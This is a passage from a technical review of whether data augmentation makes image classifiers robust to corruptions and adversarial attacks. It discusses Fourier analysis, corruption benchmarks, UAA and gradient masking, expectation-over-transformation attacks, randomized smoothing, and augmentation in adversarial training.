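In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran a similar leave-one-out test on CIFAR-10 and got a very different result. Networks trained on all the other available corruptions correctly classified 90.2% of images with impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. This is probably because their test was easier. An ordinary network already got 54.3% of these images right, whereas networks without the right noise training were near chance in Geirhos and colleagues' test. Yin and colleagues' training sets also kept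 two other types of noise. A held-out transformation can therefore be easy or nearly impossible, even when the network has trained on others from the same family.

### Why noise training can make fog worse

Yin and colleagues attribute many of these differences to spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark. Random noise adds a lot of high-frequency content, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low frequencies. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps with noise but makes it more vulnerable to fog, which disturbs those patterns.

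The table gives the percent accuracy that Yin and colleagues reported for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment, and the test corruptions did not include the Gaussian noise used in training.

| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian-noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
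| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raises average accuracy by more than five points but barely improves mCE, which falls from 100 to 98 when the ordinary network is the baseline. The scores differ because mCE averages the ratio of the network's error to the baseline's error on each type of corruption. Noise training raises the error on fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, so fog contributes a ratio of 2.8 to that average. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss how much worse the network had become in fog.

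Training on noise with the same frequencies as the test corruption does not always help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that natural images hold most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore disturbances in fine detail but can't easily do the same for broad patterns.

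AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation, although its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its edits. Variety seems to help, but their results and AugMix's don't show whether it prepares a network for any corruption or just makes it more likely that some training edit resembles the test corruption.

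### Measuring similarity between edits

Mintun and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. In one experiment, networks trained with geometric edits did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, even though none of the edits was a blur. Colour edits made no difference. The training method, like AugMix, overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look like motion blur. Removing edits that share a name with a test corruption is therefore not enough to keep that corruption out of training.

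They measure similarity with a network that has had only standard training. For an edit t, they compute the average change it causes in the network's last hidden layer:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here f̂(x) is the list of values in that layer for image x. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest of 100,000 random edits from the method. Mintun and colleagues use the nearest edit rather than the average one because a few relevant examples can be enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

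They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 subsets of nine common edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on edits closer to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C for a new test, ImageNet-C-bar. They set its difficulty so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on both tests. The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The last column divides each method's improvement on the new test by its improvement on the old one.

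| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (artistic styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| DeepAugment (pictures altered by another network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

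AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new test AugMix keeps more than half of its gain while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. This fits the similarity account, because Patch Gaussian trains on one kind of noise and AugMix on a broader range of edits. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the lost gains probably don't just reflect a harder test.

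The averages still cover large differences between corruptions. On a corruption called inverse sparkles, AugMix lowered the error only from 76.7% to 76.4%. If the average had left out two of the ten new corruptions (a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern), AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as ordinary training. A benchmark of 10 or 15 corruptions is a small sample of what can happen to a picture, and Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

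### The flat-minima account

Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a more general theory in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. Training ends near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters θ barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

Their argument starts from the fact that a small change to an image can have the same effect on the output as some small change to the parameters. Suppose augmentation produces copies in every direction within some distance of each training image, and the network learns to classify them all. The loss is then low throughout that region of images, so it must also be low throughout a corresponding region of parameters, which makes the minimum flat. Earlier work links flat minima to lower error on new data. This leads to a bound of the form

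$$\text{error on shifted data}<\text{error on augmented data}+\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}+\text{a term that shrinks with flatness}$$

Div measures the difference between the original and the shifted data. Half of it can reach 1, and it should come close to that for heavy blur, because blurred photographs are easy to tell from clean ones. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%. The Div term is also the same for every augmentation method, so the theorem can't predict that noise training will help on one corruption and hurt on another.

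The condition about directions is also hard to meet, because random edits with a handful of parameters cannot fill a region with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR image. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon check something weaker, the share of altered copies that land close to the original (within a distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 40 on ImageNet). The table compares those shares with error rates on corrupted images, all in percent.

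| Method | Close copies, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100-C | Close copies, ImageNet | Error, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 59.1 | | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 2.02 | 42.6 | 1.13 | 69.3 |
| RandAugment | 0.61 | 46.6 | 0.34 | 66.9 |
| PixMix | 0.12 | 35.1 | 0.54 | 61.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.00 | 62.3 | 1.10 | 56.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 70.9 | 0.01 | 75.5 |

RandAugment applies random edits from a fixed list, PixMix blends other pictures into the image, and StyleAug changes the image's artistic style. The results support the idea that a method must produce some edited copies close to the original image in order to help. StyleAug produces almost none and does not help on either dataset. DeepAugment produces none on CIFAR-100, where it does slightly worse than ordinary training, but many on ImageNet, where it does best.

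Yoo and Yoon's own figures contradict their claim that more close copies bring a larger benefit. PixMix has fewer close copies than AugMix but a lower error on all six of their corruption tests. On ImageNet, AugMix has the most close copies and almost no benefit, though the training set-up may be partly responsible, since Hendrycks and colleagues found a clear benefit from AugMix there, as did Mintun and colleagues. The link with flatness is also uneven, since DeepAugment's CIFAR networks are the flattest of all by one of Yoo and Yoon's three measures. All five methods left the error under an ℓ∞ PGD attack above 99%.

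### Newer models

Most of these controlled experiments use ResNets and similar networks trained on CIFAR or ImageNet. Many current vision models instead learn from huge web image collections, which almost certainly include blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Such a model may score well on ImageNet-C because it saw similar corruptions in training. To address this, *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to fall outside the training data of web-scale models.

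*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on corruptions and states that it "consistently improves robustness", citing Yin and colleagues among others. This fits the average accuracies in Yin and colleagues' study, but not the results on fog, where noise training nearly tripled the error.

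## Do random transformations stop an optimised image attack?

Ordinary random edits give little or no reliable protection against an optimised attack such as PGD, whether developers train a classifier on edited images or randomly edit each incoming image just before classifying it. Training on edited images often helps a classifier handle similar edits at preset strengths, but an optimised attack is a much harder test. Random noise does support a mathematical guarantee, but only for small perturbations and only when the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image are combined by vote.

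### Training on random edits

In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten existing augmentation methods with their own, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10, a large standard network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in several ways. FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, PGD takes ten smaller steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is another iterative search. The table shows some of their results as percent accuracy.

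| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 91.13 | 4.60 | 0.43 | 1.77 |
| RandAugment | 92.60 | 6.37 | 3.72 | 3.46 |
| AugMix | 92.02 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.69 |
| Mixup | 90.85 | 21.43 | 6.22 | 11.38 |
| Hmix | 89.57 | 25.05 | 13.73 | 12.12 |
| UAA with random erasing and AugMix | 92.29 | 54.62 | 48.83 | 46.92 |

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blended image might be labelled 70% Pomeranian and 30% fox. Hmix combines this with pasting a rectangle from one image into another. Every method except UAA falls below 14% accuracy under PGD.

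The gains of a few points from RandAugment and AugMix may not hold in a different test. Yoo and Yoon attacked a smaller Wide ResNet using seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.52% without augmentation, 0.43% with AugMix and 0.14% with RandAugment.

The benefit was larger under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, where accuracy rose from 22.3% without augmentation to 29.3% with AugMix and 34.8% with PixMix. But this attack took 20 steps of length 0.0125, so it could move at most 0.25 from its starting point. Unless that starting point was random, the attack could use only half of the permitted distance, so a better-tuned attack would probably have found more errors.

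Random edits did help against the weakest attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison, a black-box method that changes only one or a few pixels and uses no gradients. RandAugment raised accuracy under this attack from 16.3% to 53.3%, slightly above UAA's 52.9%.

### How UAA makes its perturbations

UAA trains a second network, the generator G, to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. UAA then clips the perturbation so that no pixel value changes by more than ε = 0.03, or about 7.7 of the 255 levels. The generator's training objective is

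$$\max_{\theta_G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\mathrm{clip}(G(x),-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ_G stands for the generator's parameters, f_θ is a target classifier, and ỹ is a softened version of the label y. At the start of each of ten training epochs (passes through the data), UAA gives the target classifier new random parameters and keeps them fixed until the next epoch, so the target is never trained. Wang and colleagues do this so that the generator cannot specialise in one classifier's weaknesses and has to find patterns tied to the images themselves.

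The generator stays fixed after the tenth epoch. The developer then trains the real classifier as usual, adding the generator's perturbation to each image, often along with random edits.

UAA is closer to adversarial training than to an edit from an augmentation library. A library rotates a photograph by a random angle that doesn't depend on any classifier, whereas UAA searches for perturbations that increase the loss. It keeps them within an ℓ∞ limit close to the 8/255 that researchers commonly use in attacks on CIFAR-10. The main difference from adversarial training is that UAA searches only once, and against untrained networks.

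UAA saves time by searching only once. On one graphics card, UAA with random erasing and AugMix took just under seven hours, compared with ten hours and 43 minutes for PGD training. UAA with RandAugment took about two hours but reached 33.6% accuracy under PGD attack.

The 48.83% is for UAA combined with two other methods. UAA alone reached 25.06%. In another table, Wang and colleagues give 51.17% for the same combination, with the same clean and FGSM figures. The combination's two PGD figures add up to exactly 100%, so one may be an error rate entered as an accuracy.

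### What soft labels contribute

An ordinary training label assigns 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. A soft label gives the wrong classes a little weight too. With K classes and a smoothing factor λ, the correct class gets 1 − λ and each wrong class gets λ/(K − 1). If λ is 0.1 and there are ten classes, the correct class gets 0.9 and each of the other nine gets about 0.011.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with and without soft labels and tested them under FGSM. Soft labels raised accuracy from 6.4% to 43.5% with RandAugment and from 3.8% to 44.2% with AugMix, but only from 4.6% to 16.7% without augmentation. The researchers conclude that soft labels account for much of the robustness that other papers have credited to augmentation.

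This also affects the paper's main comparison, where the figures for RandAugment, AugMix and random erasing match the networks with ordinary labels, but UAA's figures come from a network with soft labels. A fairer comparison gives every network soft labels and then adds UAA. The table shows the resulting accuracy under PGD, in percent.

| Other augmentation, with soft labels | Without UAA | With UAA |
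|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | 19.18 | 27.51 |
| RandAugment | 22.11 | 33.61 |
| RandAugment and AugMix | 30.52 | 47.44 |
| Random erasing and AugMix | 33.58 | 48.83 or 51.17 |

At face value, UAA adds 8 to 18 points, far less than the 44-point gap between AugMix and the UAA combination in the main comparison.

The effect of soft labels is itself suspicious. They add no new pictures, yet accuracy under a one-step attack rises by as much as 40 points. One possible reason is that they make the gradient a poor guide. Write z_j for the network's score for label j, and suppose the network has learned to output exactly the soft label on a training image. If the attacker uses the standard cross-entropy loss with the ordinary label y, its gradient with respect to the image is

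$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\nabla_x\,(z_j-z_y)$$

Each term in the sum points towards a different wrong label, so on CIFAR-10 FGSM follows the sum of nine directions. Its step may miss every boundary between labels, even if a step of the same size towards a single wrong label would have crossed one. An attack that tries one wrong label at a time avoids this problem. Some of the gain under FGSM may therefore come from the attack stepping in a poor direction, although the calculation doesn't measure how much.

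### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list symptoms of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradients don't lead to them:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
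- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate.

The first symptom is a warning because PGD can also reach the image that FGSM finds if both attacks have the same limit. A well-tuned PGD should therefore do at least as much damage. When it does less, its search has probably got stuck.

In Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, all 11 training methods show this symptom. The network trained without augmentation scored 2.8% under FGSM and 6.0% under PGD. AugMix scored 3.9% under FGSM and 13.2% under PGD, and the UAA combination scored 19.5% and 30.5%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the UAA combination scored 75.9% under FGSM but 82.5% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

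Their adversarially trained network is odd in the same way, scoring 49.0% under FGSM and 68.0% under PGD. They expected it to do well under PGD because it had trained on the same ten-step attack. But Mądry and colleagues' network had also trained on PGD, and it did worse under PGD than under a one-step attack, as networks normally do.

Another result suggests that the PGD attack was weak. A ResNet-18 without UAA kept 20.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, but the ordinary networks in PRBench and in Robey and colleagues' study kept almost none under optimised attacks.

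Masked gradients could explain these figures, but so could badly chosen step sizes or a smaller size limit for PGD than for FGSM. Wang and colleagues do not give the size limits for their test attacks, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. If all the attacks had the same limit, the lowest accuracy under any of them is the best available upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. For the UAA combination on CIFAR-100, that bound is the 13.9% from the Carlini-Wagner attack rather than the 30.5% from PGD.

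Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack or design an attack specifically for UAA. If the CIFAR-10 result held up, the UAA combination would be about as robust as PRBench's PGD-trained ResNet-18, with clean accuracy more than eight points higher. But PRBench used AutoAttack, a much harder test, so UAA's robustness remains unproven.

### Edits that lower robustness on their own

Many papers that report robustness from a new augmentation method also train on crops, flips and other classical edits. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each of these methods:

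- Mixup
- Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal representations as well as the images
- CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another
- Cutout, which blanks out a square
- on CIFAR-10 only, extra images from a diffusion model

The experiments varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100% and tested each method alone and with classical edits. The attack was PGD with 100 steps.

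Used alone, Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix made the networks clearly less robust than using no augmentation, and increasing the share of Mixup or CutMix images made them even less robust. Cutout was slightly harmful, and the diffusion images helped slightly at best. Classical edits alone improved robustness by a large margin. When Mixup or CutMix was added to them, the improvement over no augmentation was only slight, according to Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' summary. Researchers who test only the combination could easily credit Mixup with a gain that came from the crops and flips.

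Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on SVHN, where accuracy under PGD was 9.8% without augmentation and 1.4% with Mixup. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, accuracy was higher with Mixup than without augmentation. They also cite Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues as evidence that AugMix harms robustness when used alone, but that study did not include AugMix.

The main results use very small attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 (one pixel level) or an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, because these sizes were just large enough to show differences between the methods. In the plots for a limit of 8/255, every CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than 99% of images, with or without classical edits. So crops and flips make tiny attacks harder but give no useful protection at 8/255, the size that most defence papers use.

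To find out why the methods differ, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how often a network's prediction changes at random points a fixed distance from an image. They call this the roughness of the decision function:

$$\hat r=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i+u_{ij})\big]$$

Here s is the number of test images, n the number of random points around each one, and u_ij a random perturbation of fixed size. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Networks with higher roughness were generally more vulnerable to PGD. But in the main CIFAR-10 plots, at most about 1% of random points change the prediction, while PGD defeats the same networks on at least half of the images. Roughness can help to rank networks, but a low value is a poor guide to how well an attack will work.

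Their second explanation involves non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. They built one set of images from these features and another from robust features, then checked which set contained the image closest to each augmented picture. It was the non-robust set for 52.8% of Mixup pictures and 13.4% of pictures with classical edits.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. CutMix pictures were close to the non-robust set 53.7% of the time, but they were also closest to the robust set more often than any other method's (30.1%). Cutout had the highest ratio of non-robust to robust neighbours (2.8 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 for CutMix), but did much less harm than CutMix.

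### Random edits at prediction time

A developer can also leave training unchanged and edit each image just before classifying it. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) argues that an adversarial perturbation has a particular structure, so an edit that disrupts that structure might undo the attack and leave the picture recognisable.

The paper tests five edits. Cropping and rescaling moves the perturbation to a different place in the image. JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100 removes small variations. Reducing the bit depth to 3 rounds each colour value to one of eight levels. Total variance minimization rebuilds a smooth image from a random selection of pixels. Image quilting replaces small patches with similar patches from clean images.

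Rounding pixel values can remove most of an attacker's small changes, but it enlarges the rest. Eight evenly spaced levels between 0 and 255 are about 36 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel value by 8, the rounded value changes only if the original was less than 8 below a rounding boundary, which happens about 22% of the time for evenly spread values. The other 78% of changes disappear, but each remaining change grows from 8 to about 36, so the average shift is the same as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can concentrate on values close to a boundary.

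An attacker who perturbs the whole image doesn't know which random crop the classifier will use, and a gradient from one crop may be misleading for the next. Standard PGD can therefore fail, even though some other perturbation would fool the classifier on almost every crop.

### Averaging over the transformations

Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and the range of possible transformations, but not which one the defender will draw. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all of them. This method is called expectation over transformation, and it works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

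$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

Here t is a transformation drawn from the defender's distribution T, and n is the number of samples. At each step of PGD, the attacker draws, for example, ten random crops, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to update the pixels. The gradients vary from crop to crop, but the random variation in their average shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The loss averaged over T is a fixed function of the image, so the attacker can optimise it like the loss of any other network.

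The defence also needs to keep its clean accuracy, which makes the attacker's task easier. The classifier has to label most random versions of a clean photograph correctly, so it must respond to them in similar ways. An attacker therefore has good reason to expect that one perturbation can fool it on most of those versions.

JPEG compression and rounding pose another problem, because their outputs change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues' solution is to apply the real edit g when computing the network's output, and to pretend that g left the image unchanged when computing the gradient:

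$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation is reasonable because defenders choose edits that barely change how the picture looks, so g(x) is close to x. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. The two techniques can also be combined to attack edits that are both random and impossible to differentiate.

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The defence based on the five edits fell to 0% accuracy when the attack changed the image by a root-mean-square of 0.005 per value, or about 1.3 pixel levels. A defence by Xie and colleagues, which randomly resized and padded each image, also fell to 0%, with an ℓ∞ limit of about 8/255. Both attacks had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

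They examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on poor gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and neither showed signs of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Other work reaches the same result. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studies DeepLab v2, a model that labels every pixel in an image. Random transformations appeared to protect the model, but they gave no benefit once the attack averaged gradients over ten samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents this averaging as the standard way to attack random-transformation defences and reports that it reduces accuracy to 0%.

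Averaging increases the computation needed for each attack step, because ten samples require ten gradients. A defender can increase it further by drawing from a wider range of edits. But this only slows the attacker down, and each additional edit can reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can provide a guarantee of robustness if the label is chosen by a vote over noisy copies of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) develops a version that turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

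Suppose f labels noisy copies of a photograph x as "Pomeranian" with probability p, where p is more than one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote can change only if the probability of "Pomeranian" drops to one half or below. The proof finds the lowest value that this probability can take, whatever the network f looks like inside:

1. Let A be the set of all noisy images that f labels "Pomeranian". The original cloud puts probability p on A. The worst case is the set that has probability p under the original cloud and as little as possible under the shifted one.

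2. For a noisy image z, let u be its distance from x measured along the direction of δ. The shifted cloud's density at z, divided by the original cloud's density there, is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2-\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

3. This ratio depends only on u and grows with it. The worst set therefore contains the points with the smallest u, up to a cut-off that gives it probability p under the original cloud. There, u has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cut-off is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

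4. In the shifted cloud, u has the same spread but its mean is ‖δ‖₂. The probability of the worst set is now

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

5. This is more than one half exactly when Φ⁻¹(p) is greater than ‖δ‖₂/σ. No perturbation smaller than the following radius can therefore change the vote:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64 in ℓ2 distance. For a CIFAR image, the worst case under an ℓ∞ limit of c is that all 3,072 values change by c, which gives an ℓ2 distance of c√3072, or about 55.4c. Setting this equal to 0.64 gives c ≈ 0.0116, or about 3/255.

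The proof holds however the developer trained f, but training determines whether p is large enough to be useful. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 pixel levels, half the range. An ordinary network is unlikely to recognise many pictures under that much noise, since PRBench's ordinary ResNet-18 failed on more than half of the copies with much milder uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise of the same strength raises p, which enlarges the radius.

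This does not conflict with Robey and colleagues' result, in which training with noise left accuracy under PGD at about 1%. They used much weaker noise, and their network classified each image once, without a vote over noisy copies.

In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "Pomeranian", the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87. Using this lower bound instead of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56, and the resulting certificate also holds with 99.9% confidence.

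The number of noisy copies needed grows quickly with the radius. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR image corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975. To establish this with 99.9% confidence, the defender needs about 27,000 noisy copies of a single image, and f must give all of them the same label. More noise would increase the radius for a given p, but it also hides more of the picture, which tends to lower p.

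Image size also affects how much the guarantee covers. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ limit of only about 0.4 pixel levels. Image files store whole levels, so the guarantee does not cover changing every value by one level.

The guarantee depends on the overlap between the two distributions of noisy images. Gaussian noise can turn the original photograph and the perturbed one into the same noisy picture, so the outputs of f cannot differ completely between the two distributions. A random crop creates no overlap if the attacker has changed every pixel, because no crop of the altered photograph is identical to a crop of the original. The probability of "Pomeranian" could then fall from 1 to 0 without contradicting the defender's measurements.

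The Gaussian guarantee also does not cover the edits that people make online. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, an ℓ2 distance of 1.73, which is well beyond a radius of 0.64. An emoji usually covers hundreds or thousands of pixels.

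## What does augmentation add to adversarial training?

Adversarially trained models keep some accuracy under optimised attacks, while models trained only with ordinary augmentation lose almost all of it. Developers can combine the two methods by editing each training image at random and then attacking the edited copy. Early studies found that elaborate edits gave no improvement over the simple crops and flips already in use. Later studies raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points by combining stronger edits with weight averaging, and by about ten more by adding millions of computer-generated images.

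### Robust overfitting

People usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely gets worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that longer adversarial training does reduce accuracy on attacked test images, which they call robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

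It occurred on all four datasets they tried and was worst on ImageNet, where accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Neither gentler cuts in the learning rate nor changes in network size prevented it.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. With 1,000 images held out, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as its best test-set result of 53.3%. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack.

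Augmentation often reduces overfitting in ordinary training, so Rice and colleagues tried it in adversarial training. At the end of training, Cutout gave 51.2% robust accuracy and Mixup 50.9%, both worse than early stopping alone. Combined with early stopping, they reached 53.3% and 53.7%, barely better than early stopping alone. Weak settings did not prevent the overfitting, and strong ones made the training images too hard to learn. The only clear gain came from adding 500,000 real images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The network trained with these extra images reached 59.8% at its best point in training.

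### Why elaborate edits seemed useless

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested more edits on a larger network, a Wide ResNet-28-10. The baseline, which used mirror images and shifts of up to four pixels, had a robust accuracy of 50.8%. AutoAugment gave 50.4%, AugMix 50.1% and RandAugment 47.4%.

They also tried colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours. Their version turned 20% of images grey at every strength. With the jitter set to zero, so that only the greying remained, robust accuracy was 51.5%, slightly above the baseline. At the highest strength it was 49.5%. This two-point drop is probably real, because ten runs of the baseline varied by about 0.2 points.

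The baselines in these results already included some augmentation, so the results do not show that augmentation is useless in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues later trained the same type of network without augmentation and got 42.3%, compared with 53.7% when they padded each image by four pixels and randomly cropped it back to its original size. Padding and cropping therefore added 11 points, far more than any more elaborate augmentation has added on top of it.

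Gowal and colleagues also used AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix with their default settings, which developers had mostly tuned for ImageNet. They suggest the three methods would need further tuning to compete. When Rebuffi and colleagues tuned RandAugment and added weight averaging, it beat padding and cropping by one point.

### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's parameters, θ′, and moves it slightly towards the current parameters θ after every training step:

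$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The developer uses θ′ for predictions and discards θ at the end of training. τ sets how far back the average reaches, since the parameters from k steps ago have a weight proportional to τᵏ. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999, so their average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. At 512 images per step, this is about ten of their 400 passes through CIFAR-10.

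Gowal and colleagues found that averaging the network's weights during training adds about 1.4 points on its own. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that averaging would help more without robust overfitting, the decline in robustness late in training. This decline brings worse versions of the network into the average, so an augmentation that prevents it should make averaging more useful, even if it does not raise peak robustness.

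They tested this with Mixup, Cutout and CutMix. Their version of Cutout covers a 16-by-16-pixel square with the dataset's average colour. CutMix mixes the labels as Mixup does, but in proportion to area: if a patch from a fox photograph covers 39% of a Pomeranian photograph, the label becomes 61% Pomeranian and 39% fox.

The edit has to come before the attack. For each image, the procedure draws an edit T, applies it, and then searches for the most harmful perturbation of the edited image:

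$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(T(x)+\delta),\,y_T\big)\Big]$$

Here y_T is the label after the edit. If the attack came first, CutMix would paste a clean patch over part of the perturbation, and the network would train on weaker attacks than it faces at test time. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both orders and found that editing first was significantly better.

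The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The test attack combines parts of AutoAttack with another gradient attack, and its results are within about 0.1 points of those from full AutoAttack. The CutMix figure without averaging is inferred from a reported comparison.

| Edits in adversarial training | Without averaging | With averaging |
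|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Pad and crop | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.5 |

CutMix does no better than padding and cropping until the developer averages the model's parameters. Averaging adds about five points of robust accuracy with CutMix but less than one with padding and cropping. The final gain is 3.06 points from CutMix and only 0.91 from Mixup. With a much larger network, the Wide ResNet-70-16, CutMix reaches 60.07%, compared with 57.17% for padding and cropping.

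### Why the two work together

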